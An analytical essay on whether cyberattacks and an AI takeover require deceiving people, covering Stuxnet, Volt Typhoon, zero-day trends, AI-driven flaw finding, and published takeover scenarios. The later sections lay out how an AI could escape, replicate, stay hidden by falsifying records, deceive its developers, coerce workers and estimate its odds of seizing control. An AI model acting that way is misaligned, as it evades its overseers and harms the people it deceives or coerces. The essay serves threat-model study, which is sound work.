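The known infections began outside the plant. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the machines it had passed through, and the security company Symantec used those records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky later identified the five, most of which worked in industrial automation. The attackers presumably expected that someone who did business with Natanz would eventually bring in an infected laptop or USB drive.

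The worm copied itself onto USB drives that people plugged into infected computers. The 2009 version relied on a Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a drive, and it added a fake "Open" command to the drive's menu in case that feature was off. The version released in March 2010 used a flaw in how Windows displayed the icons of shortcut files, which let the worm run as soon as someone opened the drive.

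Once inside a network, Stuxnet spread through a flaw in the Windows printing service, among other routes, and used two further flaws to take full control of computers. Counting the shortcut flaw, it used four zero-days. Windows accepted parts of the worm as legitimate because the attackers had signed them with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The worm then searched for Siemens engineering software and for controllers attached to the arrangement of motors that Natanz used, and left other industrial equipment alone.

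The attackers couldn't count on sending instructions across the air gap, so they built the whole plan into the worm. It let the centrifuges run normally for weeks, briefly changed their speed, and then waited again. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

### Who carried it in

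Sanger's sources described both spies and unwitting helpers among the engineers and maintenance workers with access to the plant. One source said there was always someone who didn't think much about the drive in their hand.

In 2019, Huib Modderkolk and Kim Zetter reported for Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence service, at the request of the Americans and Israelis, had recruited an Iranian engineer who got into Natanz by working for a front company. He supplied information about the plant and then helped get an early version of Stuxnet inside. In 2024, Modderkolk wrote in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the agent was in fact a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, and that the worm had entered with a water pump he installed.

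Both articles relied mainly on unnamed intelligence sources, and no government has confirmed either. The articles differ on the agent's nationality and how the worm got in. Ralph Langner, a German specialist who was among the first to work out what Stuxnet did, objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of the worm.

It is still plausible that a recruited insider was involved, though there is little evidence for the details. Symantec found an early version of Stuxnet, in use by 2007, that had none of the later Windows exploits and spread only through Siemens project files, so someone probably had to take it close to its target.

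If the agent existed, the early attack involved persuasion under the broad test, because the attackers needed him and had to win him over. A front company also deceives whoever lets its workers into the plant. A contractor who took an infected drive to work without prompting from the attackers helped them unwittingly. Both accounts could be true, with the agent delivering the early version and contractors carrying the later ones.

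It is also unclear how the attackers infected the contractors. Kaspersky found that Stuxnet infected one of them about 12 hours after its makers had finished the copy used. That left very little time to deliver a drive by hand, so the attackers may have sent a fraudulent email or exploited a flaw over the internet. Stuxnet is therefore unclassified, like NotPetya, and an argument against the universal claim shouldn't rely on it.

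### Other ways across the gap

In 2021, ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built to reach isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. Isolated computers still need updates and data from outside, and people often bring these in on a drive.

A later case probably did involve a trick. ESET reported in 2024 that a group called GoldenJackal had spied on isolated computers at a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. Malware on a connected computer copied itself onto USB drives when they were inserted. When a drive was then plugged into an isolated computer, the malware collected information, which it sent to the attackers once the drive was back in a connected computer. ESET didn't recover the component that first infected the drives, but believed the component hid a real folder and took its name and icon, so that the user would open the malware by mistake.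 If so, GoldenJackal deceived the user without sending a message.

Some networks are also less separate than their owners think. The journalist Kevin Poulsen reported in 2003 that the Slammer worm had entered the internal network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. The plant's firewall would have blocked Slammer, but a contractor's connection bypassed the firewall. The worm disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor wasn't running at the time, and the operators had an analogue backup. Slammer entered by purely technical means, although it reached the plant by chance and the network wasn't truly isolated.

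The reply is partly right about isolated networks. An attacker usually needs a person to carry something across the air gap. That person doesn't have to believe a lie, but an attacker who won't lie may have to wait a long time for a suitable drive to reach the target machine, so one in a hurry has good reason to recruit or trick a carrier.

### Evidence that usable flaws remain abundant

Most well-defended systems aren't isolated, because their users need email, remote access and connections to suppliers. Whether an attacker can enter them without deception depends largely on how many exploitable software flaws are available.

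Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Otto reports that Google's monthly average was 8 in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, and that it counted 22 in August. If zero-days appeared independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 440 months. But they often appear together, as the two PaperCut flaws did that August, so one high month is weak evidence of a lasting change. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warns that its count may not include every zero-day, and better detection could raise the count.

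The number of published flaws has grown much faster. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that it passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. In September, experts had projected 96,000 by the end of December.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of those disclosed between January and August. That was still 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. If Google's two counts cover the same flaws, about three of the seven extra flaws a month were zero-days and the other four were n-days. This fits Google's conclusion, quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), that attackers were quickly exploiting known high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new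 zero-days".

Finding flaws in order to fix them can add to the supply of n-days. In early 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

Many organisations take far longer than that to install a fix. The US government keeps a list of flaws attackers have already used. Tenable reports that, in Verizon's 2026 data, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws, and the median time to fix one was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The number of listed flaws they had to deal with also grew by nearly half.

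Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the fix comes out. A few long-running zero-days can produce such an average even if attackers exploit most flaws only after the fix. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its fix and nine others three days after theirs, the average is about seven days before the fix. An administrator who installed each of those fixes immediately would still have prevented nine of the ten attacks.

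Patching times at ordinary organisations are also weak evidence about military networks and AI companies, which presumably install fixes sooner and have more ways to notice an intruder. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack well-hardened organisations by itself. That was in April 2026, and developers have released more capable models since.

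### Evidence that defenders could close the gaps

Defenders can use the same AI systems to search for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure widely used software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

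The best evidence for this approach comes from the web browser Firefox. Its developers first used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to scan nearly 6,000 files of code, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the next search, with Mythos Preview, had led to fixes for 271 more. Mozilla's formal advisory has only 41 entries because some entries cover many defects.

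Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that this favours defenders. An attacker could once spend months looking for a single flaw the developers had missed, but if a machine can find every flaw a person can find, the developers can remove those flaws first. He thinks the defects are "finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

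The number of flaws in a program is finite at any moment, but developers keep adding code. Suppose they introduce λ new flaws a year, and defenders find and fix existing ones at a rate μ, so that the number of flaws *N* changes as follows:

dN/dt = λ − μN

The number settles at λ/μ. If defenders work ten times faster, it falls to a tenth, but it doesn't reach zero while new flaws keep arriving. AI may also raise λ by helping people write more software. Markovic reports more than 1,500 disclosed flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in tools for coordinating agents. Holley's prediction therefore fits a mature, well-funded browser better than software in general.

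Repair has also been much slower than discovery. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record of flaws found with its models listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the record had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since 8 September.

The 217 fixes are only 0.6 percent of the findings, but this makes the project look worse than it is, because most of the findings aren't public and many software makers may not have heard about theirs yet. Anthropic's record lists 5,276 separate findings that nobody has withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 of these were with the software's maintainers and 193 were waiting to be sent to them. The 217 fixes are about 4 percent of the findings that maintainers have received.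 The record also leaves out some fixes, since VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which moves much of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and left nine undecided.

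VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But a successful repair programme would also keep the number low, so the number alone doesn't show that the danger was overstated. The duplicates in Anthropic's record are more worrying, having risen from two to 1,670 in eight weeks. VulnCheck thinks that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait, which would mean that attackers can find them too.

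Another approach is to write software that can't have certain flaws. Many exploits make a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the mistakes that allow this. Google wrote more of its new Android code in such languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. But a memory-safe language wouldn't have stopped the attacks on PaperCut or MOVEit, which relied on mistakes that programmers can make in any language.

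Machine-checked software offers a stronger guarantee. Its developers write a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires, and a computer checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines of code. Researchers in Australia verified it in 2009 after many person-years of work. In a later American military project, specialists took over one part of a helicopter computer running seL4 but failed to break into the rest.

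Such proofs used to cost too much for most software, and AI that writes them should make them far cheaper. But a proof covers only what its specification describes. If the specification allows an administrator to log in from anywhere, a verified program will still let in a thief who has the administrator's password.

### When fixes cause outages

In November 2026, outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency raised fears of a cyberattack. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received 6.4 million from the United States in a week. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes.

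Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed US outages on hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Companies had been under pressure to install fixes. Microsoft released 622 fixes in one day in July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found.

The evidence for each outage is weaker. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the FAA grounded flights because work on old copper cables in Arkansas had flooded the network with data. That work wasn't a security fix. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, but neither explanation shows that the company was fixing a vulnerability. Downdetector's head of research thought the timing was partly a coincidence and saw outages trending down.

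Hurried fixes probably caused some of the trouble, though nobody has published enough to show how much. Even the suspicion that they did could help attackers, because an administrator who fears that an update will stop flights or payments has a reason to test it for longer, which leaves the n-day open in the meantime.

People close to the problem disagree about whether the flood of fixes has peaked. Hendrix and Faler mention that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that it has, while Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, expects it to become much worse within months.

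### If secure software pushes attackers towards people

If defenders win this race, repairs will have made exploits rare and difficult to develop. Attackers usually take the easiest route that works, so they will deceive people more often if people remain as easy to fool as before. The universal claim would then be closer to the truth than it is today.

Attackers have already changed methods in this way. They turned to the telephone as email filters improved, and Pegasus operators who had costly exploits also sent lures. The shift would probably come first at the best-defended organisations, which matter most for a takeover.

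But attackers who face hardened software can try other software before they try deceiving people. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* quotes Google's finding that detected exploitation of browsers had fallen to historical lows while attackers abused more flaws in operating systems. Business products accounted for 43 of that year's 90 zero-days, a record share. An organisation with an excellent browser may still have a neglected firewall. It would have to secure nearly everything an attacker can reach before deception became the only way in, and even then an attacker might find a working password that someone had left in public code.

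Defenders can also make deception less useful. A hardware security key, for instance, logs its owner in only to the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake login page gives away nothing that works on the real one. If organisations adopt such tools as they repair their software, deceiving employees and exploiting software flaws will both become harder, and it isn't obvious which will be easier.

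If a company lets an AI agent approve updates or reset passwords, an attacker can try to mislead the agent instead of an employee. Since only people count as deceived, an attack that would once have been social engineering could then count as purely technical.

The Slammer worm spread without deceiving anyone, so the claim that every cyberattack depends on deception or persuasion is already false. It could still become true that no future attacker gets into the best-defended systems without deceiving or persuading someone. That would require almost perfect software, because a single usable exploit at one important target would disprove it.

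### What would show the shift

Percentages like Verizon's wouldn't be enough to detect such a change. The share of break-ins that begin with deception could rise because exploits had become harder or because AI had made phishing easier, and only the first would support the argument. Investigators would need to publish the number of successful break-ins by each route, with separate figures for organisations that install fixes within a few days. If the argument is right, the number of exploits at those organisations should fall while the number of deceptions holds steady or rises.

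Authorised test attacks would give a more direct answer. The many organisations that pay specialists to try to break in could forbid a random half of the teams to contact or mislead staff, and leave the other half unrestricted. If the restricted teams succeeded less and less often over several years while the others kept getting in, that would show deception was becoming necessary. Repeating the test with AI agents would show whether the same was true for them.

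Exploit prices are another indicator. Brokers such as Zerodium offer extra for phone exploits that need no click. If that premium grew much faster than prices in general, it would suggest that attacking without the victim's cooperation had become harder.

Researchers can also estimate how many flaws remain in a program by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 300 flaws, another finds 200, and 150 appear on both lists. The first search found three quarters of the flaws that the second one did. If it found three quarters of all the flaws, the program has about 400, of which 50 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one search to find tends to be hard for the other. If Mozilla is right, repeated searches of Firefox should find fewer new flaws each time, even with a stronger model.

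## Whether entry without deception can lead to power without deception

Some people accept that an AI could break in by purely technical means but still think it would have to persuade people before it held real power, because a machine's owners can unplug it or refuse an order that looks wrong.

Distinguishing access, damage and control helps to test this view. Access is the ability to read data or run programs on someone else's machine, which OpenAI's agents had at Hugging Face. Damage means stopping or destroying something, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. A takeover requires control, which means getting machines and people to keep doing what the attacker wants even after the owners notice and try to stop it.

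### What machines alone can provide

An attacker with access can copy data, destroy it, or run programs on the compromised machine without anyone's cooperation. An attacker can sometimes steal digital money the same way. In August 2021, someone exploited a flaw in Poly Network, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, and took about $610 million without needing anyone to approve a payment. Keeping the money was harder. Tether, which issues one of the stolen currencies, froze about $33 million of it, and the thief returned nearly all the rest within weeks.

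Damage can be just as short-lived. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but they couldn't make the grid work for them. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. The hackers had got in by phishing, but intruders who used only technical means would have faced the same engineers.

An AI would need electricity, repairs and obedience, among other things, for lasting control. Electricity and repairs are easier to get than obedience because an intruder can have them without asking. A power company supplies a data centre because the owner pays the bill, and a technician replaces a broken part because that is his job. Neither has to know that an intruder is using the machines.

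So an intruder can need people's work without needing to persuade them. But it gets that work only while it stays hidden. Keeping quiet, unlike falsifying records, is not obviously deception, because it only leaves people with the beliefs they already had.

### Volt Typhoon

The best real example of hackers holding access for a long time is Volt Typhoon, a group that the American government says works for the Chinese state. China denies this. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a warning issued with other agencies in February 2024, reports that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam.

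The group typically got in by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or remote-access gateway. It could find zero-days, but it often used published exploits. In one case it probably got in through an unpatched firewall, where it found an administrator's login. None of these methods involves deceiving anyone. After some of the break-ins, the group also targeted the personal email accounts of important technical staff. CISA doesn't explain how, so the group may have used deception at that stage.

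Once inside, the intruders copied the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords, and probably worked out the passwords on their own machines. They could then log in with real administrators' accounts and use the network's own tools, with hardly any malware for a security program to detect.

In some networks, the hackers kept their access for at least five years and did little with it except study the network and return for new passwords. At one organisation, they probably copied the account database from three servers over four years.

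The American agencies are highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, such as the controls for water and electricity. CISA (2024) repeated in March that the attacks would come during a major crisis or conflict with the United States. The evidence for this purpose is indirect. The choice of victims made little sense for ordinary spying, and the intruders' inactivity suggested that they were waiting. In one confirmed case, they had reached a control system and could have moved to another.

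No public report describes Volt Typhoon disrupting any of these services. The group spent five years inside a water company's network without gaining any say in how the company ran, because the staff still decided what to pump and what to repair. If the group stopped the pumps, it could also lose its access, because the company would look for the cause.

Access can still give an attacker leverage. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that American officials at a meeting in Geneva had taken remarks by their Chinese counterparts as an admission of the attacks and a warning about Taiwan. A sincere threat deceives nobody, although it counts as persuasion under the broad test used earlier. But it works only if the victim gives in, and it gives the victim a reason to search its networks.

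Volt Typhoon's long stay depended on concealment. The intruders deleted selected logs and disguised file names, and they may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours so that nothing would look odd. They got in without deceiving anyone, but if misleading the staff in this way counts as deception, they probably couldn't have stayed for years without it.

### How four accounts of AI takeover get from access to control

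Volt Typhoon had a government behind it, with an army and a supply of electricity. An AI acting for itself would have to get such things somehow, and published accounts differ on how:

- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through sheer numbers.
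- METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers AI agents that operate outside human control and earn money to run more copies of themselves.
- AI 2027 is a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a race between the United States and China leads to an AI killing all humans.
- Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their 2025 book. A study guide, SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the plot in detail.

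| Account | What hacking achieves | How people become involved | Is their involvement necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Servers for the AIs to use, and cover for what they do there | AIs recruit allies with lies, threats or sincere promises | No, it is one option among several |
| METR | Possibly the escape itself, and some of the money | AIs run scams and buy chips through shell companies | No, but it is a convenient source of income |
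| AI 2027 | Very little, because the AI never needs to escape | The AI deceives its developers, then advises politicians | Not strictly, but it is safer than an open coup |
| SuperSummary | A stolen copy of Sable, and perhaps money and chips | Sable scams, bribes and befriends people | Their work is, until robots can replace them |

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. He argues that these copies could earn money and do research, but people could still shut down the relatively few places that housed most of them, so the AIs would need a headquarters that was safe from shutdown.

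He suggests that human allies could rent or buy the property. The AIs could also exploit flaws in their owner's servers and make it look as if they were doing their assigned work. If they already operated enough drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory. Faking the work would deceive the owner's staff. Defending territory wouldn't require a lie at that point, but in his scenario the AIs mostly behave well until they are ready to act, so people don't see the danger in time.

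METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents spreading in large numbers. It estimated that they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking over 5 percent of the fraud in which criminals pose by email as a boss or supplier and ask for a payment. Such fraud depends on deception, but an AI able to steal cryptocurrency as the Poly Network thief did wouldn't need to deceive anyone for income.

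The AI in AI 2027 has superhuman hacking skills but no reason to use them to escape. Its developers keep giving it more responsibility, including for the company's computer security. It hides its goals and designs a successor, Agent-5, that shares them. Agent-5 then wins the trust of officials, mainly by giving them better advice than anyone else can.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story in AI 2027 would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. According to the summary on the AI 2027 site, the AI mostly asks people to do what they already wanted to do. Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup much earlier, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off.

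Sable does more hacking. It steals its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in an eight-terabyte file that would take about 18 hours to copy at a billion bits per second. It then gets the use of 2,000 powerful chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which copies of Sable break into the developer's systems and replace a smaller model with one Sable designed. An AI could in principle do all this without fooling anyone.

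Sable also relies on people early on. It does remote freelance work, using generated video to pass as a human in job interviews. It bribes researchers, and a human go-between helps it set up robots in a remote barn. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks are air-gapped. Eventually it releases a disease whose victims need its help to survive, which lets it keep useful workers alive until robots replace them.

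Yudkowsky and Soares describe these details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. The Spectator reports their view that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them. A Lawfare review objects that the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

All four accounts include deception, which is some evidence that it would be useful. None of them argues that an AI must lie to succeed. They also don't refute the claim that deception is necessary at some point, because they don't describe a complete path from entry to lasting control in which nobody is deceived.

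### Paying people without deceiving them

An AI with money could hire people honestly. In AI 2027, workers move to new industrial zones for very high salaries, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses. They get paid and know that an AI is giving the instructions, but they don't know what it plans to do with the factories.

Whether these workers have been deceived depends partly on whether they would have taken the job if they had known. If they would have refused, they were hired through a false belief, even if nobody lied to them directly. An AI could avoid this problem by hiring only for harmless tasks that people would do for any customer, such as repairing a cooling system. For some purchases, it may not need to deal with a person at all. Karnofsky points out that customers can rent server time without appearing in person.

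Obedience is harder to get without deception. An AI that sends orders in a general's name deceives the soldiers who follow them, while one that gives orders openly needs the soldiers to accept its authority. They might accept it if a government had knowingly put the AI in charge, but then the AI's power would come mostly from the government's decision rather than from hacking.

### Whether robots would remove the need for people

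Robots could do some of the work that people now do for AI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for robot safety, write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands", while AI with a robot body acts directly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that people already run factories and perform surgery from a distance, so a sufficiently capable AI with the right equipment could do so too.

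An attacker can break into a robot that takes instructions over a network, so the more physical work robots do, the more an attacker could achieve by purely technical means. Automation could also make recovery harder by removing manual switches and the staff to reach them, both of which the Ukrainian engineers needed.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, about a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, when AIs could keep themselves running and growing even if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this milestone would destroy itself as well. But she thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on workers too, so dependence alone doesn't rule out a takeover.

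In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at under 10 percent, and his middle estimate is 50 years.

Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands, which can sense pressure and move precisely. He also expects robots to break down too often and cost too much to repair. Another obstacle is unwritten knowledge, such as how to adjust a particular machine in a chip factory. Cotra replies that robots' main weakness is their intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on the work that limits chip production.

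Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. Suppose that manufacturers make 10,000 useful robots in the first year, that production doubles every year, and that each robot replaces one person. Replacing 20 million people would then take about 11 years if the robots never wear out, 12 if each lasts a year, and 18 if each lasts only a week, as in one of Lee's examples. Steady doubling would therefore overcome even very poor reliability, but part of Lee's objection is that robots this useful don't exist yet, so the doubling hasn't begun.

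An AI could take power while it still needed people. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of willing people, and hopes they would refuse. Cotra expects the number needed to shrink as automation spreads. Once an AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might be able to rely on those it had coerced or who wanted it to win.

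A later Planned Obsolescence post divides the change into stages. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep an industry running without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the industry down more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the industry would do better without people. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because the tractors would stop if nobody could work. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by the time all of AI production reaches supremacy, and thinks AIs could then easily take over if they wanted to.

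*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI able to kill everyone and survive would need robots and factories comparable in size to the world economy. Building on that scale would be hard to hide, so people would have to allow it, as they do in AI 2027. A commenter on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) suggests that permission would stop mattering once AIs had enough military power on their side to stop anyone else from taking their resources, because they would then control those resources directly.

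### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers can show how the steps combine. Suppose an AI has to pass five stages by technical means alone, with these chances of success:

1. It breaks into a useful network: 0.9.
2. It stays there for months: 0.9.
3. It takes enough money and computing power to run many copies: 0.8.
4. It keeps them after people start looking for it: 0.6.
5. It secures electricity, repairs and obedience without deceiving or persuading anyone: 0.3.

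The chance of passing all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.117,

or about 12 percent. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.117)¹⁰ ≈ 0.71,

or about 71 percent. A path that usually fails can therefore become likely to succeed if an AI, or many different AIs, can keep trying.

The AI's overall chance of success depends most on the last stage, which is the hardest. A perfect method of breaking in would raise the chance for a single try only from 12 to 13 percent, while doubling the chance at the last stage would raise it to 23 percent. If the AI could also lie to people or bribe them at the last stage, and this raised the chance there to 80 percent, the total would be 31 percent. An AI might therefore choose deception even if it had some chance of succeeding without it.

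Real stages aren't independent. Multiplying the chances is still correct if each number is the chance of passing a stage for an AI that has passed all the earlier ones. But people often estimate each stage separately, which can make the result too high or too low. An AI that has stayed hidden for months is probably more capable than most, so it has a better chance at later stages. But stealing a lot of money attracts attention, which makes the next stage harder.

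Repeated tries aren't independent either. Defenders who catch one attempt can fix the flaw it used and watch for similar attacks. Several attempts may also fail for the same reason. Suppose the 0.3 at the last stage is the chance that robots are good enough for any AI to pass it, and that otherwise no AI can. The chance that at least one of ten tries would succeed is then still about 30 percent, because more attempts don't help if the robots aren't good enough.

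All of these numbers are made up, and nobody has the evidence to replace them with reliable ones. Many recorded break-ins provide evidence for estimating the first stage, but no AI is known to have reached the last.

### How much of the need for people remains

The strongest reason to think an AI would need people is their labour. Today's AI systems would stop without the people who run power stations, make chips and repair machines, and no exploit can change that. But most of these people would keep working for their own reasons, and an AI with money could pay for much of the remaining labour. Needing their labour therefore doesn't mean the AI would have to persuade them of anything beyond accepting ordinary wages.

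An AI is most likely to need deception while people can still switch it off. To stay hidden for months or years, it would probably have to falsify something, as Volt Typhoon did while it was only waiting. An AI that was also building up money and hardware would have much more to conceal.

An AI could avoid deception during that period if people knowingly gave it power, or if it could make a threat they believed and couldn't remove. Both are possible, but both require people to go along with it. A takeover in which nobody was deceived or persuaded would probably need automated factories, power stations and weapons that an attacker could seize through software and then defend, and people haven't built enough of these yet.
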